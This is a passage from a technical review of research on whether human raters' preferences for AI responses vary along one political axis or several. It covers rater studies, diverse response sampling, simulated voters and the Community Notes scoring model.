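This doesn't rule out a political axis. Stray and colleagues point out that Community Alignment has no political prompts, so raters had little opportunity to disagree about politics. PRISM does include controversial subjects, but the researchers had a median of only 15 held-out comparisons per person. The artificial preference they planted there was strong and raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. A political preference that affected a few conversations per person would be much harder to find.

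### Five qualities and four kinds of rater

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, collected ratings of AI responses and data on the raters' politics. They recruited 1,095 people, 563 in the United States and nearly all the rest in Germany. Each person rated five responses on five qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The qualities were toxicity, stereotypical bias, helpfulness, sensitivity (how thoughtful, encouraging and open a response is) and emotional awareness (whether it recognizes the user's emotions). Raters used a five-point scale to show how far they agreed that a response had each quality.

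All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The responses came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, or to focus on equality. As a result, the responses varied widely, and some were very offensive.

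People disagreed about 85% of the responses, but that figure isn't very informative because any difference on the five-point scale counts as disagreement. Each response had 3.1 raters on average, and three people choosing at random would disagree 96% of the time. More interestingly, the ratings of different qualities didn't reduce to a single scale from good to bad. Of the responses that people rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 21% as toxic and 34% as stereotypically biased.

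Ali and colleagues then estimated how each characteristic of a rater affected each kind of rating, holding the others constant. Their results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means the odds of a higher rating are 27% greater in the first group than in the second, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Quality | Conservatives vs liberals | Men vs women | Ages 51–60 vs 18–30 | Black vs White raters |
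|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.94 | 0.82* | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| Stereotypical bias | 1.04 | 0.79* | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.59* | 1.11 |
| Sensitivity | 1.28* | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.58* |
| Emotional awareness | 1.27* | 1.01 | 0.90 | 1.44* |

Raters' politics predicted their ratings on two of the five qualities. According to the abstract, conservatives rated responses 27.9% higher on emotional awareness, but in the regression that figure is for sensitivity, and the figure for emotional awareness is 27.1%. Both are differences in odds, so the differences in the share of raters who agreed are smaller. If 40% of liberals agreed that a response was emotionally aware, an odds ratio of 1.27 implies that about 46% of conservatives would.

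The two political differences are also the least certain of the seven significant results, with the highest p-values (0.006 and 0.010). The regressions contain 70 comparisons of this kind, so three or four would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Even if the political differences are real, they explain very little of the variation in ratings. On the regression's scale, a gap of this size between two equally large groups accounts for less than half a percent of it.

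The pattern across the table is stronger evidence against one shared axis than the size of any single effect. If all these differences came from one axis, each group would have an average position on it, and each quality would depend on it to some degree. The effect of belonging to a group (in log-odds) would be the gap between the two groups' average positions multiplied by how strongly the quality depends on the axis. Every column of the table would then show the same pattern, but stronger, weaker or reversed.

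The columns for conservatives and Black raters roughly match, since both groups gave higher ratings for sensitivity and emotional awareness and differed little on the rest. But men differed from women on toxicity and bias, and people in their fifties differed from the youngest group only on helpfulness. None of these three patterns is a multiple of another, so at least three dimensions are needed. The match between conservatives and Black raters doesn't look much like a left-right divide either, because most Black Americans vote for Democrats.

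This evidence is still about averages. The regression has no term for whether conservatives preferred the responses written from a Republican perspective while liberals preferred those focused on equality, which is where a political axis would most likely appear. The researchers could test for this, because they know which instruction produced each response and the politics of most raters.

If politics caused most of the disagreement, raters who shared the same politics should mostly agree. Ali and colleagues measured agreement within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For toxicity, it was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, compared with 0.38 among women and among men. So dividing the raters by politics left most of the disagreement about toxicity in place. But politics didn't predict toxicity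 ratings, and agreement about emotional awareness could show a different pattern.

The ratings cover only one topic, gender. Because gender is politically contested, politics might matter more here than for a typical prompt, but it could matter even more for prompts about taxes or immigration. In PluriHarms, which covers many kinds of harm, political affiliation did predict ratings. The gender study's sample also included only 208 conservatives, compared with 587 liberals, and the same label covers Americans and Germans, whose parties divide over different questions.

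### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues also tested whether the differences between groups carry over into models. They used direct preference optimization to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to score the trained models' responses.

Models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness scored 4.9 percentage points higher on that quality than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on White raters' ratings instead of Black raters' made a similar difference, 4.6 points. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of these choices significantly affected both emotional awareness and toxicity. That again suggests separate dimensions, because moving a model along a shared axis should affect both.

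Conservatives rated the responses as more emotionally aware than liberals did, yet the models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher. This can happen because the training uses only which responses each group rated above others, not how high its ratings were overall. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and its scores may reflect a standard of emotional awareness closer to liberals', so a conservative judge might have reversed the ranking. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, but that doesn't show whose idea of emotional awareness is right.

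How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than whose ratings they used. They prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and compared each resulting model with the untrained one.

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | 0.039 |

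Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information that majority voting suppresses. But part of the gap may come from the amount of data, since keeping every rating provides about three times as many labels as keeping one per response, and raters were unanimous on only a small minority of responses.

Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting, because both give each response one label. It did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about degree, such as the difference between a response that three people found mildly toxic and one that two found harmless and one found vile. In a related test, reducing the five-point scale to agree or disagree cut the improvement from 0.242 to 0.198. These results are a reason to avoid majority labels, but they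 don't show that a model needs to represent individual raters, since an average is a single score per response.

### Ratings on political questions

Stray and colleagues covered the topics missing from the gender study. They chose 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and immigration, and wrote a question for each to establish which side a participant was on. They called the sides "for" and "against" to avoid treating every issue as a contest between liberals and conservatives.

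The researchers generated eight responses to each of 200 prompts based on Reddit posts. Five were the default responses of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama models. Of the other three, all from GPT, one argued for one side, one argued for the other, and one gave a short paragraph to each. Participants rated the responses without knowing which model had produced them or how the researchers had prompted it.

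A participant's side affected ratings of some responses much less than others. Approval of the two-paragraph responses differed by less than 5% on average between the opposing sides. On average, people rated these responses less than 10% lower than responses that argued entirely for their own view. Two people at opposite ends of a political axis can therefore give the same response the same rating, and their positions can be seen in the data only when some of the responses take sides.

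The default responses of every model except Grok received higher average approval from the liberal side. On a few issues, though, most models' default responses got more approval from the conservative side, and Grok leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others. A single score for a model's political lean would not show that the lean can reverse from one issue to another.

Each participant answered seven questions about a response and the model behind it, on topics including approval, bias, fairness and trust. The answers were strongly correlated, which Stray and colleagues take as evidence of a single underlying attitude, approval. This doesn't show that raters differ along a single axis, because they could all treat the seven questions as interchangeable and still approve of different responses for many unrelated reasons.

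### Do raters' backgrounds carry over through neutral conversations?

Raters' politics could also influence a model even if the training data has no political content. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model trained to like owls could pass this preference on to another model through lists of numbers unrelated to owls. Two researchers at Stanford tested whether something similar happens with human raters, a possibility they call subliminal preference transfer. They planned to compare political groups, but PRISM doesn't record politics, so they compared countries.

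Researchers took PRISM conversations on neutral topics from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, and extracted about 600 preference pairs for each country. They used these pairs to train four copies of a very small language model, with half a billion parameters. Then they gave each model survey questions that people in those countries had already answered, and scored from 0 to 1 how closely its answers matched each country's.

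All the scores were between 0.70 and 0.75. The American model scored 0.022 higher on American opinion than on the other three countries', and the British model scored 0.021 higher on British opinion. But the Chilean and Mexican models scored lower on their own countries' opinion than on the others', by 0.033 and 0.016. None of these differences was statistically reliable. The British model matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the Chilean model did.

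The researchers also compared the writing styles of the American and British models. Three of 22 features differed reliably, all by small amounts. For example, the American model used more colons and the British model more question marks. A classifier given all 22 features identified the model correctly 52.7% of the time. The researchers describe this as barely above chance, but always guessing "American" would be right 51.7% of the time, because 150 of the 290 texts came from the American model.

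These results make a strong effect unlikely in this setting, but a few hundred neutral comparisons may be too few to change opinions a model learned from its original training text. The experiment also grouped raters by country, so it doesn't show whether ratings by liberals and conservatives would have a different effect.

### Choosing raters by lottery

If raters don't represent the public, developers can change whose ratings count without changing the form of the reward. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) use sortition, the lottery with quotas that organizers use to choose members of citizens' assemblies. Their quotas matched US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. From PRISM's 1,394 usable raters, they drew a panel of 145, the largest that could meet every quota to within 10% of its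 target.

They tried two ways of using the lottery. The hard panel keeps only the ratings of the 145 people drawn. The soft panel keeps everybody's ratings but weights each person by their chance of being drawn. If πᵢ is rater i's chance and Lᵢ is the model's average loss on that rater's comparisons, the soft panel minimizes

(1/145) × sum over raters of πᵢLᵢ

This equals the hard panel's average loss over all the panels the lottery could draw. A rater from a group with few members in PRISM gets a high πᵢ and so has more influence.

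To compare the resulting models, Sana and colleagues used 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on in an earlier project. They generated 40 questions for each principle and had GPT-5.2 rank the models' answers five times per question. Among 8-billion-parameter models, the soft-panel model beat the one trained ordinarily on all raters in 52.0% of comparisons, and the hard-panel model beat it in 61.8%. The hard-panel model also beat a model trained on 230 raters marked in PRISM as representative of the United States, in 57.6% of comparisons.

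Sana and colleagues attribute these gains to representativeness. The soft panel's small but reliable advantage fits that explanation, but the hard panel's much larger advantage fits less well, because both methods aim at the same population. Other differences may have contributed. The hard panel had only 5,737 comparisons instead of 57,750, and since every model trained for the same number of steps, the hard-panel model went through its data about 20 times instead of twice. The models kept the same order after shorter training that equalized how much they changed. But the researchers drew only one panel, with only 56 of its 145 members in the United States, and another draw might have performed better or worse.

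Politics was not among the quotas, so a panel could meet all seven and still lean heavily left or right. If raters differed only along a political axis, balancing the panel politically would be enough. The quotas also apply to each characteristic separately, so a panel that is half women and half graduates meets both quotas even if every graduate is a man. However developers choose or weight the raters, the trained model still applies the same trade-offs to every user.

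### The same rater on another occasion

Raters sometimes give the same response very different scores, although all these analyses treat a rating as a measurement of something lasting. The PRISM rater who scored the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100 is one of 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues examined in detail. In each case, someone scored exactly the same prompt and response from the same model at least twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases for their large differences, so they can't show how common such instability is.

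They judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real preference, usually because the exchange was too trivial to have an opinion about. In 14, they thought the rater had formed a preference on the spot. For example, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the rater had in mind. Four cases looked like carelessness or confusion about the task, and only one seemed to involve a real but unsettled opinion.

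PluriHarms compared ratings of differently worded prompts with the same meaning. Of 281 such comparisons, 71% differed by no more than 15 points, but 17% differed by more than 30. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a more technically worded request for much the same thing. Raters' demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics did little to explain who was inconsistent, so politics doesn't seem to be the source of this noise.

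Average ratings can still look stable. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), new people rated PRISM responses as text, and their average was within half a point of the original raters'. When people heard the responses as audio, the average was about 7 points higher. Because the raters were new, the close match for text shows only that errors and differences largely cancelled out in the average.

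### How noise can look like extra dimensions

Suppose raters score ten responses and all lasting disagreement lies on one axis, which affects every score equally. Each score also includes random noise with the same variance as the axis's contribution. The scores for any two responses then have a correlation of 0.5, and principal component analysis attributes 55% of the variance to the first axis and 5% to each of the nine others. The first axis captures all the lasting disagreement, but an analyst might conclude from the 55% figure that it misses nearly half. If the noise variance were three times as large, the first axis's share would drop to 32.5%.

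In a real sample of 100 raters, chance alone would typically make the largest of the nine spurious axes about three times as large as the smallest. An analyst could easily mistake the largest for a real second dimension, and could probably find a plausible name for it.

Testing on new ratings guards against this, because noise in one set of ratings doesn't help predict another. Eldagla and colleagues give an example with LoRe, an earlier method that also assigns each rater personal weights on several directions. LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it trained on but only 61% of new ones, which was worse than the pretrained reward model with no personal weights. With a single direction, it did about as well as that model, because the additional directions had mostly memorized the training data.

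Held-out tests don't catch every mistake, because some effects of inconsistency are predictable. In PluriHarms, less consistent raters tended to give lower average harm scores (the correlation between inconsistency and average score was −0.65). A factor analysis could therefore find an axis running from lenient, inconsistent raters to strict, consistent ones. This axis would predict new ratings well but might have little to do with values. Part of the correlation may come from the scale, because someone who gives nearly every prompt a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

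Noise can also hide a real axis. If lasting views account for 55% of the variance in ratings, as they did in the policy survey of Americans, a true correlation of 0.5 between politics and lasting views appears as 0.37. Common ways of preparing preference data can make this worse. Sana and colleagues treated any difference in score as a preference, so a response scored 71 counts as preferred to one scored 70. But in PRISM, the same person often gave near-identical items scores 15 or more points apart.

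Asking the same people again, as the policy survey did, would distinguish lasting but unusual tastes from passing moods. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating even a small subset of items would help, and this would add little to the cost of collecting ratings.

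## Experiments on responses and simulated raters: why data can look one-dimensional

Asking people the same question twice can separate lasting tastes from passing moods, but only for tastes that the responses bring out. If none of the responses to a prompt mentions religion, the ratings won't show whether raters wanted a prayer, even if the raters are perfectly consistent. The data can then show fewer dimensions of disagreement than the raters have.

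The ideal point model, in which a rater at x chooses between responses y and z according to x·(y − z), shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose raters' views on politics and religion vary independently, each with variance 1. For a given pair of responses, the variance of x·(y − z) across raters is then

(political gap between y and z)² + (religious gap between y and z)²

If the responses differ by 1 on politics and 0.2 on religion, the total is 1² + 0.2² = 1.04, and politics accounts for 96% of it. The raters disagree about religion just as much as about politics, but an analyst who saw only pairs like this one would find a single strong political axis. If the two gaps were swapped, the same raters would appear to differ almost entirely about religion.

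### Two dimensions of values

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real chatbots leave out such differences. In one example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model rarely writes faith-based replies, raters can't show that they prefer them.

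The researchers took two dimensions of value differences from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who derived them from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People with traditional values stress religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, while people with secular-rational values put more weight on reason and are more accepting of social change. The second runs from survival to self-expression values. People with survival values give priority to economic and physical security, and tend to have low trust in others and be wary of outsiders. People with self-expression values emphasize individual autonomy, tolerance, protecting the environment and having a say in political decisions.

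Inglehart and Welzel developed these dimensions to describe differences between societies. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), societies tend to become both more secular and more self-expressive as they grow richer and better educated. This moves them diagonally across the map, and Beugelsdijk and Welzel calculated that a single factor might describe the differences between countries well enough. People within one country don't necessarily differ along the same diagonal.

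Zhang and colleagues chose the dimensions before their main survey. They started with four from earlier research: the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, individualism versus collectivism, and views on gender roles. In an exploratory study, about 200 people in each of five countries judged prepared responses and wrote some of their own. The two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions separated people's preferences most clearly. The main survey could therefore show that people differ along these two dimensions, but not how many others there are.

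### What people chose

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a funny wedding toast, and chose among four responses to each. Two responses represented opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and the fourth was the default response of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. About 70% of the prompts used one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions.

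The researchers scored each choice 0 for a traditional or survival response, 0.5 for a balanced one and 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression one, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. Most people were near the middle, but in every country a substantial share fell in each of the four quadrants. Results were similar across the five countries, even though Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions separate countries well on questions about God or abortion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompts were about everyday, nonpolitical matters.

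Some of this spread is probably due to chance. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default response, which Americans picked 61% of the time. An American saw roughly 14 relevant prompts, so five or six choices remain, or fewer than three per dimension if the prompts were evenly divided. Someone who picked at random three times on each dimension would land inside one of the four quadrants 55% of the time and exactly on a dividing line otherwise. The scatter therefore overstates how much people's lasting values differ, and measuring by how much would require a second round of questions.

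The default response was also popular elsewhere. Italians chose it 53% of the time, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with 25% for random choice. The default response usually leaned toward secular-rational or self-expression values. Including it shifted people's scores toward self-expression, but many people in every country still scored on the survival side, and scores on the traditional–secular dimension remained balanced.

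### What the models wrote

Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 language models and collected 20 responses per prompt from each. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged whether each response was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive, than the balanced response people had seen. On the prepared responses, its judgments matched the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time. A response only slightly more secular than the balanced one counted as fully secular, so the scores better show which way a model leans than how far it leans.

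In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in the quadrant for secular-rational and self-expression values. Scores in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way, though less consistently, and in Hindi some models' scores moved toward traditional and survival values.

The researchers report that the English responses match only 41% of human preferences, meaning that 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both dimensions. The other 59% don't necessarily dislike what the models write. Americans chose the default Llama response, which was typical of these models, more often than the three alternatives combined.

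A model's average can also mask occasional responses of another kind, so checking sets of candidate responses is a more direct test. Raters usually see at most four responses at a time. When the models wrote four responses separately, at least one expressed traditional values in 15% of sets on average, and at least one expressed survival values in 30%.

If all prompts and models were alike, 15% coverage would mean that about 4% of individual responses were traditional. Only about 8% of randomly drawn pairs would then contain exactly one traditional response. Real prompts and models vary, but the calculation shows how few comparisons might carry any information about this dimension.

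Raising a model's temperature makes its output more random by giving less likely words a better chance, but this didn't reliably produce a wider range of values. More random output can still give the same secular advice in different words.

### Asking for different responses together

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. To do this, they ask one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values." The model can then make each response different from those it has already written, which it can't do when it writes them separately.

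The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one response expressing survival values rose from 30% to 53%. The instruction didn't mention either dimension. Many sets still lacked a traditional response or one expressing survival values.

The next experiment tested how this affects training. The researchers prepared three sets of candidate responses to the opening prompts from PRISM. The first contained responses that Llama 3.3 70B wrote separately, the second contained PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third contained diverse responses that Llama wrote together. GPT-4o then chose among four candidates at a time as if it were a rater who cared about only one value. When it found no difference, the researchers broke the tie at random, so those labels contained no information about the value.

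They used these choices to train two Llama models by several methods and had GPT-4o compare the trained models with the originals. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference. The table shows the win rates for the larger model after direct preference optimization.

| Target value | Separate responses, one model | Separate responses, 21 models | Diverse responses, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
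| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

The simulated rater had the same preference throughout, so differences between the columns come mainly from the candidate responses. Using 21 models instead of one improved results only a little, but asking one model for varied responses improved them a great deal. These varied responses gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size. The exception was the smaller model when the researchers showed it examples of survival-oriented choices instead of training it on them.

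Training harder on PRISM's original responses was no substitute. After reinforcement learning on them with only a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, some models answered "no" to almost everything.

GPT-4o both labelled the data and graded the results. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can learn a given preference, but it doesn't show whether people with traditional values would like the trained model. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, so their evidence that diverse sampling helps with other kinds of disagreement is weaker.

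### Variety makes disagreement possible to measure

The researchers used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons. The raters were 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries, not the 15,000 people in the survey. In the first turn of each conversation they chose among three diverse responses and a default one, and in later turns among four diverse responses.

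In this dataset, Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit from giving raters their own directions, so diverse candidate responses are not enough to reveal lasting differences between raters. The default response may have been broadly popular, as in the survey, which would strengthen the direction that all raters share. The lack of politics in the prepared prompts may also have contributed, although annotators could raise it in prompts they wrote themselves.

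Community Alignment does record annotators' politics, but not all of them think of themselves in left–right terms. The share who said they didn't ranged from 16% in Brazil to 31% in Italy. A one-axis political model would still have to put them somewhere, probably in the centre, alongside people with moderate views.

### Models asked to take a political side

When developers ask a model for diverse responses, the model determines how the responses differ. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, give a reason to expect that the responses will differ politically in mostly one way. They gave a 70-item political questionnaire to seven models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each model completed it ten times without special instructions and ten times as each of 12 personas, such as a radical economic leftist or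 a moderate social authoritarian, for a total of 63,700 answers.

Each persona took a side on either economic or social questions, but the models' answers tended to shift on both. The answers clustered around left-wing economic views with progressive social views, and right-wing economic views with traditional social views. The other two combinations were rare.

The personas hadn't specified those combinations, so Bućan and colleagues ran two follow-up tests with personas that stated both positions. In one, the four personas were left-libertarian, left-authoritarian, right-libertarian and right-authoritarian. Six of the seven models came closer to the left-libertarian and right-authoritarian corners than to the other two, by 2.7 to 11.4 points on average, on axes running from 0 to 100. Grok showed almost no difference. The second test replaced libertarian and authoritarian views with progressive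 and traditional social views, and all seven models came closer to the left-progressive and right-traditional corners.

The researchers also joined each model's four average positions to form a quadrilateral and measured how much of the political plane it covered. In the libertarian–authoritarian test, coverage ranged from 13% to 39%. Four models reached all four quadrants, while Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini stayed closer to their usual positions. These figures are lower limits because four personas can't show everything a model is able to write.

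Suppose a developer used such a model to write candidate responses, and all the responses lay on the diagonal from left-libertarian to right-authoritarian. A left-authoritarian rater at (−1, 1) and a right-libertarian rater at (1, −1) both project to 0 on that line. They would look like centrists with the same preferences, although they disagree on both economics and authority.

Adding more models might not help much, because the seven models responded to the personas in similar ways. Under the strongest personas, the changes in answers had an average correlation of 0.66 to 0.81 between pairs of models. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that candidates from 21 models were little better for training than candidates from one.

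The questionnaire itself may cause part of the diagonal. If an item counts toward both the economic and the government axis, a model can't change its answer without moving on both. Bućan and colleagues say they would need a different questionnaire to separate this effect from a tendency in the models. The models also had to choose from five levels of agreement, and might combine positions more freely in ordinary writing.

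### A narrower spread after alignment training

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the assistant's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Projecting the activity onto this direction gives each prompt a partisan score.

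Across 84 prompts, on subjects from abortion to cooking steak, the original model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25. After alignment training, they ranged from −0.01 to 0.39. The standard deviation fell from 0.235 to 0.07, so the variance fell by about 90%. The models also continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in different ways. The original model wrote in the foundation's voice, while the aligned model described it from the outside.

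Tam found the partisan direction in the trained assistant and then applied it to the original model, whose internal activity may represent politics differently. A high score in the original model therefore doesn't reliably mean "Republican," and part of the narrowing may come from measuring both models with a direction found in only one of them. The assistant's average score of 0.169 isn't evidence of a Republican lean either, since its responses were balanced and most of the offset came from the congressional tweets used in the analysis.

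The study also measured the spread across prompts, whereas raters choose among several responses to the same prompt. A model could vary little from one subject to another and still offer different views on each. Tam's result makes a narrow range of responses to each prompt more likely, but it comes from one small model and doesn't measure that range directly.

### Simulated voters

Some researchers also replace the raters, by asking a language model to answer in the role of many different people. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, compared simulated voters with 1,991 real adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil, who had used online platforms to choose between pairs of policy proposals. The researchers told a model each person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale, and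 asked it to make the same 20 choices.

The researchers then fitted one two-dimensional map of voters and proposals to the human choices and another to the simulated choices. To compare the maps, they rotated, shifted and rescaled the simulated one so that its proposals lay as close as possible to the same proposals on the human map. In the main comparisons, the simulated voters' positions had only 0.4% to 10.5% of the variance of the human voters' positions.

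One model, Qwen3-32B, nevertheless produced a clear left–right axis in Chile. A classifier given simulated voters' positions on the model's map, together with basic demographic information, could tell left from right with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 67.4% when it was given real people's positions instead. But Qwen's voters had only 6.2% of the human variance, and their choices matched those of the corresponding people just 52.3% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

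The variance figures need some caution because the rescaling can itself reduce variance. When the human and simulated proposals match poorly, the best fit shrinks the whole simulated map toward its centre, including the voters. If the matched proposal positions had a correlation of 0.25, this alone would reduce the proposals' variance to about 6% of the human figure, and the voters' variance by the same factor. In Chile, the distances between proposals on the human and simulated maps had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.14. Some of the apparent loss of variety could therefore come from a failure to arrange the proposals as people did.

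A comparison within each map avoids this problem. The distance between the average left-wing and right-wing voter on Qwen's map was 59.4% of the human distance. Because variance depends on squared distance, the simulation kept about 35% of the variance due to this gap, compared with 6.2% of the total variance. The left–right gap therefore made up nearly six times as large a share of the total variance in the simulation as among real people. Rescaling the map doesn't affect this ratio because it changes both percentages by the same factor.

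The same figures imply that the left–right gap accounts for no more than about 18% of the total variance among the real voters, since 35% of the variance due to the gap fits within 6.2% of that total. That is close to the 14% of variation in Americans' policy answers that Lauderdale and colleagues attributed to a single axis, although the two studies measured different things.

### Why recovering the axis did not recover the people

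Qwen's axis came from the prompt. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia removed the left–right position from the profiles, the classifier's accuracy on the simulated voters fell to between 52% and 56% across the three models they tested, below the 57% that always guessing the larger group would have achieved. Accuracy was high with the full profile because the model used a number it had been given, which is much easier than working out what a particular person wants.

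A profile with three facts also leaves out most of what distinguishes people. The 1,991 Chileans had 607 different profiles, and 87% of the people shared a profile with someone else. At temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely answer, two simulated voters with the same profile give the same answer to the same pair of proposals, while real people of the same age, sex and politics often differ. The researchers note that such sparse profiles alone can limit variety, so the study doesn't show how much variety a model could recover from a fuller description.

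The model didn't use the left–right position correctly. For each proposal, the researchers calculated how much more the right favoured it than the left did, then compared the results for real and simulated voters. In Chile the correlation was −0.44, so Qwen's simulated left and right tended to divide the opposite way from the real left and right. The classifier could still tell the two simulated groups apart because it needed only a consistent difference between them.

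The prompt had given positions such as "3/10" without saying which end was left. Adding labels for the extreme left and extreme right changed the correlation to 0.41, making the simulation more recognizably political. But agreement with the real people rose by only about four percentage points, averaged over both orders of the proposals. In the original order, the simulated voters' variance fell from 6.2% to 1.6% of the human figure.

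Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed 12% to 31% of the simulated voters' choices across the three countries and three models. An analyst could mistake this order effect for a difference of opinion, particularly since different voters saw different pairs.

A Bradley–Terry model with one popularity score per proposal predicted the real voters better than the language models simulating them did. On each Chilean participant's last two choices, it was right 67.9% of the time, compared with 53.0% to 61.4% for the three language models, depending on the prompt and the order of the options. The two-dimensional map fitted to people's earlier choices did slightly worse than the popularity scores, at 66.2%, even though it gave each person a position. Eighteen earlier choices per person may have been too few to estimate those positions well.

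Human inconsistency probably accounts for some of the variation missing from the simulation. Each person's position on the human map came from a few choices, and the researchers had no second set of answers to show which differences would last. A simulation could represent people's views without reproducing their passing moods, but it would need to distinguish people who share a place on the left–right scale, and Qwen had almost no information for doing so.

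## A deployed one-axis model: Community Notes

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia gave their language models each voter's position on the left–right scale. Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write and rate corrections to posts, has no such information about its raters. It estimates each rater's position on a single axis from their ratings alone, then uses those positions to find corrections, called notes, that people on both sides consider helpful. These notes appear publicly under the post. Researchers call this method bridging-based ranking because it rewards agreement between people who usually disagree.

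Twitter began testing the system in the United States in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first a note needed 84% of its raters to call it helpful, so a political camp that supplied enough of the raters could get a note published without support from anyone else. In February 2022 the company switched to the one-axis model. Meta has since adopted the same principle. Under the rules in Meta's *Community Notes*, a note appears only if people who disagreed about earlier notes agree that it is helpful.

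### How the model scores a note

A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict each rating as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ·fₙ

Here μ is a constant for all ratings, iᵤ is how lenient rater u is, and iₙ is how helpful note n seems regardless of viewpoint. The rater's position on the axis is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ. Their product raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

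The note's score is iₙ, which alone determines the note's status. In the 2022 version, Community Notes displayed notes that scored at least 0.40 and marked those that scored −0.08 or less as not helpful. Notes with scores in between needed more ratings.

The fitting procedure chooses all these numbers together to keep the squared prediction errors small, plus a penalty for large numbers. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each constant, rater term and note term, but only 0.03 times the square of each position. Because of this difference, the model attributes ratings to viewpoint whenever it can. Suppose a note has been rated only by five left-wing raters, all at −1, and all of them call it helpful. Either a high score or a left-wing position for the note would explain these ratings. With μ and the rater terms at zero, the combination with the smallest penalty attributes about five sixths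 of the approval to position and leaves the note a score of 0.17. With equal penalties, the score would be 0.50.

### Three notes

Now suppose 40 left-wing raters at −1 and 10 right-wing raters at +1 judge three notes. A partisan note pleases everyone on the left and nobody on the right. A moderate note pleases 70% of each side. A religious note pleases all believers, who make up 80% of each side, and nobody else. For simplicity, μ and the rater terms are again zero, and we ignore the penalties.

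| Note | Average on the left | Average on the right | Average of all 50 | Score (iₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Religious | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

For the partisan note, the prediction must be 1 for raters at −1 and 0 for raters at +1. So iₙ − fₙ = 1 and iₙ + fₙ = 0, which gives a score iₙ of 0.5 and a position fₙ of −0.5. Having four times as many raters on the left doesn't raise the note's score. Ratings of the moderate note don't depend on the rater's position, so its score stays at 0.7 and it now ranks above the partisan note, as the designers intended.

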